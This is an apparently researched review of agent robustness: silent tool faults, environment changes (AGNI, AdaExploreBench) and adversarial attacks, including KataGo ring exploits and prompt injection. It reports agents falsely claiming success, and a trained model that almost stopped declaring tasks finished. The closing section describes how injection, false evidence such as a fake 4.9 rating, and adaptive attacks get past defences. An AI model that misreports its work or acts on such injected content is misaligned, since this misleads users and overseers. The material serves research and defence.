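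Even agents that noticed an error often failed to repair it. They succeeded 65.5% of the time when they called the tool that had produced the wrong value a second time, and 38.7% of the time when they didn't. Repeating the same request would have returned the correct value. Some agents obtained usable evidence and then misused it. One recovered two topics and merged them, although its instructions were to choose one.

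Zhang and colleagues then added a separate step in which the agent considered whether to trust or verify each result before using it. This was more forceful than Kraishan's one-line reminder, and all three models noticed more errors and rechecked more values. Their success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all.

### Retry, find another way or stop

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests whether agents choose the right response to a fault. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each fault is either explicit or silent, and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so the agent should retry. If the fault is permanent, it should switch to another tool, or stop and report the problem if there isn't one.

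Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with a prompt that warned them about unreliable tools, the models recovered far less often from silent faults:

| Average recovery | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

The silent faults were designed to be detectable by common sense alone. They included negative prices, percentages above 100 and completed bookings without a confirmation number. The low recovery rates are more striking because the faults were so easy to spot.

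Unlike Kraishan's reminder, the warning helped, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on tasks with temporary silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. It was also more specific than the reminder, telling agents to check for missing fields and unreasonable values. That detail, or how obvious the errors were, may explain why only the warning helped. The warning also told agents to stop if no tool could do a necessary step. On some tasks with permanent faults, stopping counted as success, so the prompt partly gave away the answer.

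Agents didn't always change their plans after noticing a permanent fault. In one example, an agent recognised that a tool's output was corrupt but still went on to a later step that depended on it.

Larger models were better at recovery, but recovery improved slowly with size. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks and 5 points in recovery. These estimates are rough because they are based on only six models.

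### Faults in instructions and tool descriptions

An agent can also go wrong because of false or missing information about the task. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one of four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedure, notes from earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. They removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, for twelve kinds of change in all. They left the tools' live results unchanged and kept every task solvable, although the agent sometimes had to ask the user for missing information.

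Ten models attempted 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents) and 25 tasks across various software applications (Toolathlon). When the tasks were altered, the models' average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. A high score on the unaltered tasks did not guarantee a small drop. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered tasks, 88.0, but fell to 47.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6.

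Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. It never suspected that anyone had altered its input. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Since the researchers selected only failures, these runs can't show how often the model noticed a problem and recovered.

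One APEX-Agents task shows how a small omission can lead to a confident wrong answer. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer's market value was 17.1 times its yearly earnings, and it was paying 4.5 times the earnings of the target company, which earned $466 million. The value added was therefore

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars.

Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the notes, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure and reported the purchase price, 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.

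### Training agents on failures

Most training examples show tools working, so agents get little practice at recovery. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on more than 50,000 recorded runs. About 80% of the runs contained a failure followed by a recovery that GPT-5 wrote. During later tasks, the trained agent also compared each new failure with a catalogue of more than 55 examples and followed the advice for the closest match. For instance, the advice is to wait and retry when a server is overloaded, and to end the task when an access key is invalid.

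With both the training and the catalogue, the recovery rate of one model, Gemma-3-12B, rose from 23.75% to 89.68%. With the training alone, it was 61.4%, so both seem to have helped. False claims of success fell from 71% of failures to about 17%.

These gains are large, but they come mainly from handling explicit faults. The published examples are mostly error codes, timeouts and badly formatted data. The agent finds advice by comparing error signatures, and a wrong value, such as a balance of $1,400, has no error signature to compare. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results. The study provides good evidence that models can learn what to do about a visible failure, but little evidence on whether similar training would help them notice a wrong value.

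### Why do agents accept wrong results?

Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result. Two findings support this. Agents noticed three quite different explicit faults at nearly the same rate. Zhang and colleagues tested the same agents with an obvious failure and with a wrong value at the same point, and the agents did better after the obvious failure. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested even missed errors they should have caught with common sense.

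Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered tool descriptions for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool lowered the model's success rate by 5.3 percentage points, while giving a tool a false description lowered it by 21.1 points. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error. The study had only 19 cases of each kind, with different mixes of tasks, so this result is suggestive at best.

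People also accept wrong output from automated systems when nothing about its presentation suggests an error. An attacker who can alter a tool's results could exploit this same trust in agents.

However, agents miss some faults because nothing in the result looks wrong. If the agent has never seen the balance before, $1,400 is as believable as $1,000. Kraishan's 58.8% is an average across wrong values that an agent could have caught, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity, and others that it may have had no way to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that agents noticed 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% to 12% of wrong categories, which an agent can often recognize only if it remembers the rest of the task.

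### Checking against a second source

When a result contains no clue that it is wrong, the agent needs other evidence. The simplest check is to call the tool again, and *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a second attempt as a strong remedy for one-off faults. If the fault repeats, though, agents often check and still adopt the wrong answer. Dip and colleagues found that sending every call twice helped with temporary faults but not with lasting ones. Sending every call twice can also do harm, because the repeated calls included bookings, payments and messages.

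A better check compares the result with something that must be true. Suppose a catalogue holds 240 human tissue samples, 60 of them from the liver, and an agent asks how many human samples are from the liver. The service ignores the liver condition and returns 240. Dip and colleagues had the harness send two more queries, one for human samples that are not from the liver and one for all human samples. The liver and non-liver counts should add up to the count for all human samples. In a working catalogue, 60 + 180 = 240. The faulty service ignores the liver condition in both queries, so the two counts add up to 480 instead of 240.

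They tested seven open models on counting tasks in which the fault repeated on every call:

| Safeguard | Wrong answers under silent faults |
|---|---:|
| None | 74.0% |
| A second model judges the result without extra queries, and the harness blocks what it rejects | 70.8% |
| The harness runs the check and warns the agent | 70.1% |
| The same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
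| The harness runs the check and withholds a count that fails | 1.7% |

The second model did poorly because it had no evidence that the count was wrong. The warning provided that evidence, and the agents took some notice of it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in normal runs to 0.43, and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers, but they usually still reported the count.

This complicates Kraishan's explanation, since a warning is also an explicit message. But an error message usually arrives without a value, whereas the warned agents still had a number to report. The models may also have assumed that they had to give a number, because permission to say "cannot be determined" made such a difference. Even with that permission, wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

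Newer models also gave wrong answers. Without a safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4% of runs with a fault. A warning cut this to 11.3%, but two other GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong answers more than half the time after a warning. When the harness withheld the count, each of the three models gave wrong answers at most 1.4% of the time.

Withholding a bad number doesn't give the model the correct one, so the open models mostly said the count couldn't be determined, and their correct answers under these faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check also misses errors that are consistent with one another. On six new types of fault, the harness reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

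Agents recovered much more often when the harness turned a silent fault into an explicit one. Dip and colleagues gave the open models documentation for nine real databases with one search condition misnamed. Without a safeguard, the models answered correctly 3.5% of the time. When the harness checked each request against the database's published list of conditions and rejected any name not on it, they answered correctly 70.8% of the time.

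## Do agents revise their strategy when the environment changes?

A change in the environment can make an agent fail even when every tool works. For example, a method that used to work can give the wrong result after someone upgrades a program or changes a default setting. Unlike with a one-off tool fault, retrying won't help, so the agent has to work out which of its assumptions has failed and find another way to do the task.

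### Earlier work on open worlds

Researchers have studied this problem for years under the name open-world learning. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, describe it as detecting, characterising and adapting to unexpected changes in the structure of an environment. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, add that the agent must adapt quickly, from little experience and without developers to retrain it. (MUSE, which predicts its own success, faced unfamiliar tasks, but their rules stayed the same while it worked.)

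A change matters only if it breaks something the agent assumed, as with the read-only folder. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) gives the example of a Monopoly game in which half the properties suddenly cost five to ten times as much. An agent that learned to play under the old prices would soon go bankrupt. One that checks whether it can afford each property before buying might do much better.

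From 2019 to 2023, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called *SAIL-ON*, which aimed to build systems that could cope with surprises such as an enemy's unexpected move or unfamiliar terrain. Ten teams built agents, and six other teams designed the tests and kept the changes secret. Holder and colleagues explain that developers who write their own tests can't be truly surprised. Most of the tests used games and simulators, including Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. An agent played a series of games, and partway through, the testers changed something and left it changed. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how the agent also had to signal once it was confident that it had detected a novelty, so the testers could score detection separately from performance.

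*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a Monopoly agent that recorded the rents, dice odds and other features it expected, compared them with what it observed, and updated the formula it used to value each possible move. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three simpler opponents.

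The agent won 76.5% of games before any change. After a change, it won between 28.9% and 94.4%, depending on the type of change, and it correctly detected the change in 32% to 90% of trials. It didn't always play better when it detected changes more often. When the testers made difficult changes to the position or grouping of properties, the agent detected them in only 32% of trials but won 81.6% of games. When they added difficult new kinds of object or action, it detected them in 48% of trials and won 28.9% of games.

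Holder and colleagues similarly concluded from the programme as a whole that an agent's performance after a change didn't depend directly on detecting it, and that identifying the type of change helped little. Some agents coped simply because their methods didn't rely on what had changed.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

The Monopoly agent had an explicit list of expectations to check. A language model agent usually has no such list, and its assumptions show only in the commands it chooses. Singh and colleagues therefore built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), an automated system that extracts assumptions from successful runs and breaks them one at a time. It tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. GPT-5.5 does all the work that needs a language model:

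1. An agent attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. A model compares the attempts and lists what they took for granted: what the agent expected to find, which tools it could use, what it was allowed to do and how commands would behave.
3. A model proposes changes to the environment that would each break one of these assumptions.
4. A model builds the changed environment and writes a solution adapted to it. The user's instruction and the definition of success stay the same.
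5. AGNI runs both solutions in the changed environment and checks that only the adapted one succeeds.
6. The agent attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must show a genuine adaptation, and none may cheat.

In one task, the agent had to count the lines in log files where the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO appeared. Successful runs used grep, a standard search tool, and assumed that the files used the usual text encoding. AGNI saved the same logs in UTF-16, which here put a zero byte between the letters. The search then returned a count of zero without an error message.

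A GPT-5.4-mini agent doubted its word searches when they returned zero matches, so it inspected the files' raw bytes and identified the encoding. It then decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. An agent using the stronger GPT-5.5 also found the zeros suspicious, but it repeated its searches and concluded that the words weren't there.

Singh and colleagues chose 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 also rated how likely each change was to arise in practice, and gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5. Every model used the changed part of the environment in more than 90% of its runs, so other models rarely avoided the changes by using different methods, even though the changes targeted GPT-5.5's assumptions.

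### Measuring the loss

Each changed task has two versions. In one, the agent has to discover the change for itself. In the other, a short note in the instruction states what has changed but gives no hint of how to deal with it. If P_base is the success rate on the original tasks, P_novel the rate on the changed tasks and P_disc the rate with the note, then

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

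recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap.

On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 97.0% of attempts at the original tasks and 74.5% of attempts at the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 22.5 points. The note recovered between 59.2% and 82.1% of each model's gap. GPT-5.5's disclosure gain was therefore between 13.3 and 18.5 points, and its success rate with the note was between 87.8% and 93.0%.

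Singh and colleagues tested seven models with the same harness and five attempts per task. The results for the first and third collections were:

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed | Gap, Endless Terminals | Gap, Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% | 22.5 | 9.1 |
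| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% | 18.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% | 49.2 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% | 36.4 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% | 40.9 | 14.3 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 39.8% | 30.7 | 16.5 |

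On TB-Lite, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6%. Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but trailed it by 12 on the changed ones.

The gap alone can be misleading, because the success rate of a model that rarely succeeds can't fall far. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-OSS-120B's gap was half the size of GPT-5.4-mini's, but GPT-OSS-120B lost more than half of its original success rate, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 39%.

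These figures don't measure how often agents fail when real systems change. AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution, so some drop in performance is almost guaranteed. It also keeps only tasks that GPT-5.5 can solve in both versions, which probably inflates GPT-5.5's score relative to the others'.

### From seeing a change to dealing with it

To find out where the agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks. An agent counted as recognising a change if it explicitly treated something as unexpected, as diagnosing it if it identified the cause well enough to guide a response, and as revising its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle.

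| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 fell behind at diagnosis. In about a quarter of all runs, it recognised a change but didn't find the cause. Singh and colleagues conclude that weaker models have trouble turning recognition into a diagnosis and a new strategy. The same figures suggest that GPT-5.5 has more trouble recognising changes than responding to them. It dealt with nearly every change it recognised, and most of its losses came from the fifth of runs in which it never recognised one.

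GPT-5.5 judged its own runs here and had information on which ones had succeeded, although it was instructed not to infer the earlier stages from the result. This could have raised its own figures somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference.

Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8%. After a repeat, Grok-4.20's next step was another repeat 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Some models also gave up early. Mistral-Large-3 ended 31% of its runs immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

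Even a small mistake in diagnosis could make a run fail. One task was to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages, and AGNI had added a setting that stopped pip from searching for packages. A GPT-OSS-120B agent restored pip but found that it still couldn't install anything. The agent blamed the Python version without checking and declared the repair complete. In another run, the same model read pip's settings, removed the restriction and installed a package.

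An agent can also understand what happened and still accept the wrong result. A Kimi-2.6 agent had to restore a lost update to a biography using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. AGNI had set Git to reuse an earlier decision to keep the old text. The agent read the biography and recognised that Git had kept the old version, but saved the file because Git had marked the conflict as resolved.

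Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the change before revising its strategy. GPT-5.5 completed 96% of runs in which it did both and 68% of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. This seems to contradict SAIL-ON, where identifying a change did little to help. The difference may be partly because the Monopoly agent could put a new rent straight into its formula, while a terminal agent has to work out a remedy that fits the cause. But changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix, so the comparison doesn't prove that the diagnoses caused the successes.

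### Extra reasoning and advance warning

More reasoning between commands helped some models. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success on changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its adaptation gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B's success rose from 22.2% to 35.3%, but its gap shrank by only four points. Kimi-2.6's success on changed tasks peaked at 74.7% with medium effort and fell to 70.8% with high effort.

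A note telling agents about the change recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average. The rest of the gap presumably remains because some changed tasks are harder even for an agent that knows what has changed. The note helped with both detection and diagnosis, so the result doesn't show which kind of help the agents mainly needed. They also received the note before they had made a plan, so they had no failing strategy to abandon.

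### When the only clue is a worse score

Terminal agents often get clues such as an error message or a strange file name. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly all such clues. Agents have to learn a hidden rule by experiment, and the rule later changes without notice.

In one scenario, the agent is a production planner. For each order, it chooses one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another production line. It sees eight figures about the order, but only three determine the best action, and it doesn't know which three. Before each batch of eight orders, it can invent up to 16 test orders and see how every action would score.

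The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh of the 12 batches. Another figure replaces one of the three relevant ones, and one of the other two reverses its effect. The agent keeps its test results and past scores, but the orders it has already handled disappear from its record. It can discover the change only by noticing that its scores have dropped or running new tests. The benchmark has 256 such episodes, set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

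Wang and colleagues report a calibrated accuracy of

(p − b)/(1 − b),

where p is the average quality of the agent's choices, on a scale from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best, and b is the average quality of random choices. Random choices therefore score 0% and perfect ones 100%. To measure whether agents understood the change, they asked them to describe the rule before and after it, and compared the differences with the truth.

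The table also includes two easier versions, one in which the rule never changes and one in which it changes but the agent can still see the cases it has handled.

| Model | Standard version | Rule never changes | Past cases stay visible | Change recognition (standard version) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | – | – | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 44.5% |
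| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 6.3% |

Six models did clearly better than chance before the change. Their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level in the last two batches.

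In 36.3% of episodes across all eight models, the agent gave exactly the same description of the rule before and after it changed. GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6% of its episodes. When the rule changed which figures mattered, agents identified the change 33.5% of the time, but they identified only 10.8% of the reversals. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, which gave credit for a reversal only if the agent had the direction right both before and after.

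GPT-6 Sol missed a rule reversal in the production scenario despite having evidence of it. The original rule favoured a milder action when the output rate was rising, and the new rule favoured a stronger one. After the change, the agent tested two orders that differed only in output rate. At the higher rate, the score for authorising overtime rose from −0.08 to 0.12, while the score for the milder option of reordering the work fell from 0.67 to 0.51. When the agent then received an order from a line whose output rate was falling sharply, it chose the strongest action and scored −0.33. Reordering the work would have scored 0.50. At the end, the agent correctly named the three relevant figures but still described the effect of the output rate as it had been under the original rule.

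More testing didn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of tests before every batch, the average number of different test cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, and GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 7.9 points.

An agent's choice of tests matters more. Repeating a test from before the rule changed is a good way to detect the change, because the same case scores differently only if the rule is different. Within each model, agents that repeated more old tests tended to recognise the change better, although the correlation was modest (0.37). GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old test per episode on average.

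The number of tests is also some indirect evidence that the agents detected the change. GPT-6 Sol ran an average of 99 different tests per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't. Its falling scores seem to have prompted it to investigate, even when it didn't reach the right explanation. GPT-6 Luna ran about 23 when the rule changed and 21 when it didn't, so it apparently didn't investigate much more.

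### Do the two studies agree?

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents reason well enough once they have informative evidence, and that their main difficulties are obtaining it and recognising when old evidence is out of date. Across the seven models compared, keeping past cases visible raised accuracy by an average of 10.3 points, while keeping the rule fixed raised it by 5.3. They infer that agents choose uninformative tests, although they didn't measure test quality directly.

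According to Singh and colleagues, the difficulty comes later, when the agent has already recognised a change and has to diagnose it. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In a terminal, a failed command often provides evidence of a change even if the agent isn't looking for it. The planner sees only a falling score, which a few difficult orders could also cause, so it has to design a test to find out whether anything has changed before it can diagnose the change.

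Running a well-chosen test is part of diagnosis, so the two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Both studies also found agents keeping an assumption after the evidence contradicted it. But Wang and colleagues probably overestimate how well agents use evidence. Even when models could see past cases, none scored above 70.3%. In the production scenario, GPT-6 Sol had the two results it needed and still kept the old rule. Extra evidence can even lower performance if the agent trusts it for too long. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.9 points lower when it could see its past cases, and it almost stopped repeating old tests.

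### Training agents to adapt

Ordinary training makes agents better at their tasks without making them much more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 terminal tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. They then tried ECHO, which also trains the model to predict the terminal's output.

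They then replaced half the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, so the model practised 4,000 tasks in both original and changed form. In a further experiment, the model also labelled each command by its purpose, such as diagnosing or verifying. The table shows how each version of the model did on Endless Terminals tasks that weren't in the training data.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap |
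|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, original and changed tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same, with labelled commands | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

GRPO training in changed environments nearly tripled the model's success on new changed tasks and slightly improved its results on the original ones. Asking this trained model to label its commands raised its success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6% without further training. Training with the labels from the start raised it to 37.9%. The labels may help because the model has to decide what a command is for before writing it, which gives it a chance to stop and investigate.

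The gains carried over only weakly to other tasks. On TB-Lite, success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary GRPO training to 5.0% with training on both original and changed tasks. AGNI generated the changes used in training and testing, so the model may have partly learned what AGNI's changes typically look like.

Singh and colleagues then tried to reward good recovery. One version gave the model extra reward for trying a new fix after it had labelled a command as diagnosing or revising. The model used one of these labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%, but its success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The reward depended on the labels and on whether the next command was new, and could not measure whether a diagnosis was correct.

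Another version rewarded the model for checking its work after its last change. Checking rose from 49.4% of runs to 87.3%, but success on changed tasks stayed almost the same, at 38.0%. The model also almost stopped declaring its tasks finished, doing so in only 0.3% of runs.

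## Can agents recognise a deliberate attack and resist it?

An attacker can make an anomaly look normal and, if the agent rejects it, come back with another version. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attacks were independent, an agent that resists 99% of them would have a 63% chance of giving way at least once in 100. Real attacks are rarely independent, because an attacker may learn from each failure and an agent may resist some attacks however often they are repeated.

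### How superhuman Go programs lost

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to enclose territory and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes this search as a form of self-reflection and tests whether it protects the program from an opponent built to exploit it.

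KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

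A new adversary, trained against the protected program, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of games against the original version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

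The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo estimated its chance of winning throughout these games, but for most of a typical defeat it wrongly put that chance above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. More search made KataGo's evaluation of the decisive positions more accurate and the adversary's wins less frequent, but the search still relied on a network that evaluated rings incorrectly. KataGo also had no separate process for working out why its opponent kept making such odd moves.

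### Training against a known attack

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way, and the original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the adversary further against the improved program, raising the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. This training used 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one. Another adversary won 91% of games by exploiting an unrelated weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly.

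Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search level. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

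The defences made some attacks require more resources, and the fresh adversary won less often when KataGo searched more. But most successful attacks still used a ring. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, while KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Go should also be relatively easy to defend because an opponent has a limited number of legal moves, whereas an attacker can send a language-model agent almost any text.

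### Injected instructions and false evidence

A language-model agent receives the user's request and tool results in the same prompt, so it can mistake text it should only read for commands. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "instruction boundary collapse", and prompt injection exploits it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Before Microsoft fixed it, a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose private data without any action by the user.

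An agent can look for an injected instruction because it is a command from a source with no right to give one, but false evidence contains no command. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant in a delivery app. One restaurant is rated 4.5 and the attacker's is rated 3.9. Restaurants write their own descriptive tags, so the attacker can put text there.

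If the tags contain a command to ignore the other restaurants, a program that reviews the agent's actions can spot the command and block the order. But the tags can also contain a false rating of 4.9 for the attacker's restaurant. An agent that accepts this rating is following the user's instruction correctly when it orders from the attacker, so the program approves the order. The false rating resembles the wrong values in Kraishan's experiments on tool faults, except that the attacker can pick a believable number and knows which decision it will affect.

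### How often do current agents resist injections?

How well agents resist deliberate attacks varies greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

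If those attempts had been independent, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt would have led to a breach in about 86% of cases after only ten attempts. The actual breach rate was below 86% even after 200 attempts, so the risk must have been uneven. Some attacks apparently failed repeatedly, while others succeeded quite easily. Averages can therefore hide situations in which an agent is very vulnerable.

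Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time across 19 scenarios, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. The rate stayed close to zero after 100 attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran these tests with the UK AI Security Institute, so they don't depend only on the developer's own attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

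Coding agents have improved too. In tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.41% of cases, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). The route of the attack still matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attackers addressed it directly and higher ones when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how most injections reach an agent.

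A failed attack doesn't prove that the model recognised it. Reco, a security company, found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores but behaved very differently. Opus often identified the injected instruction, explained what was suspicious about it and declined. Fable returned an empty response in 61% of all cases, and Opus did so in 1%. An empty response can keep the user safe, but it doesn't show that the model understood the attack or tell the user that someone is trying to manipulate the agent.

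A model might also be more careful because it recognises that it is being tested. Even an accurate success rate applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compare this with older research on image recognition, where defences that stopped known attacks repeatedly failed against slightly different ones. They tested 12 defences for language models, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

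The attacks followed a cycle in which an attacker proposed some text, saw how the defended model responded and used the result to write a better version. In some tests the attacker was a language model, which either learned from rewards or changed and combined earlier attempts. Other tests used an optimisation method that needed access to the defended model's internal calculations. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

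The original reports gave attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences were designed to keep the agent focused on the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after each piece of outside material. Fixed attacks against these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search raised this to more than 95%, and people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

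One successful attack presented its harmful steps as prerequisites for the user's task. Repeating the user's request to the agent didn't help, because the harmful steps could still appear to be part of carrying it out.

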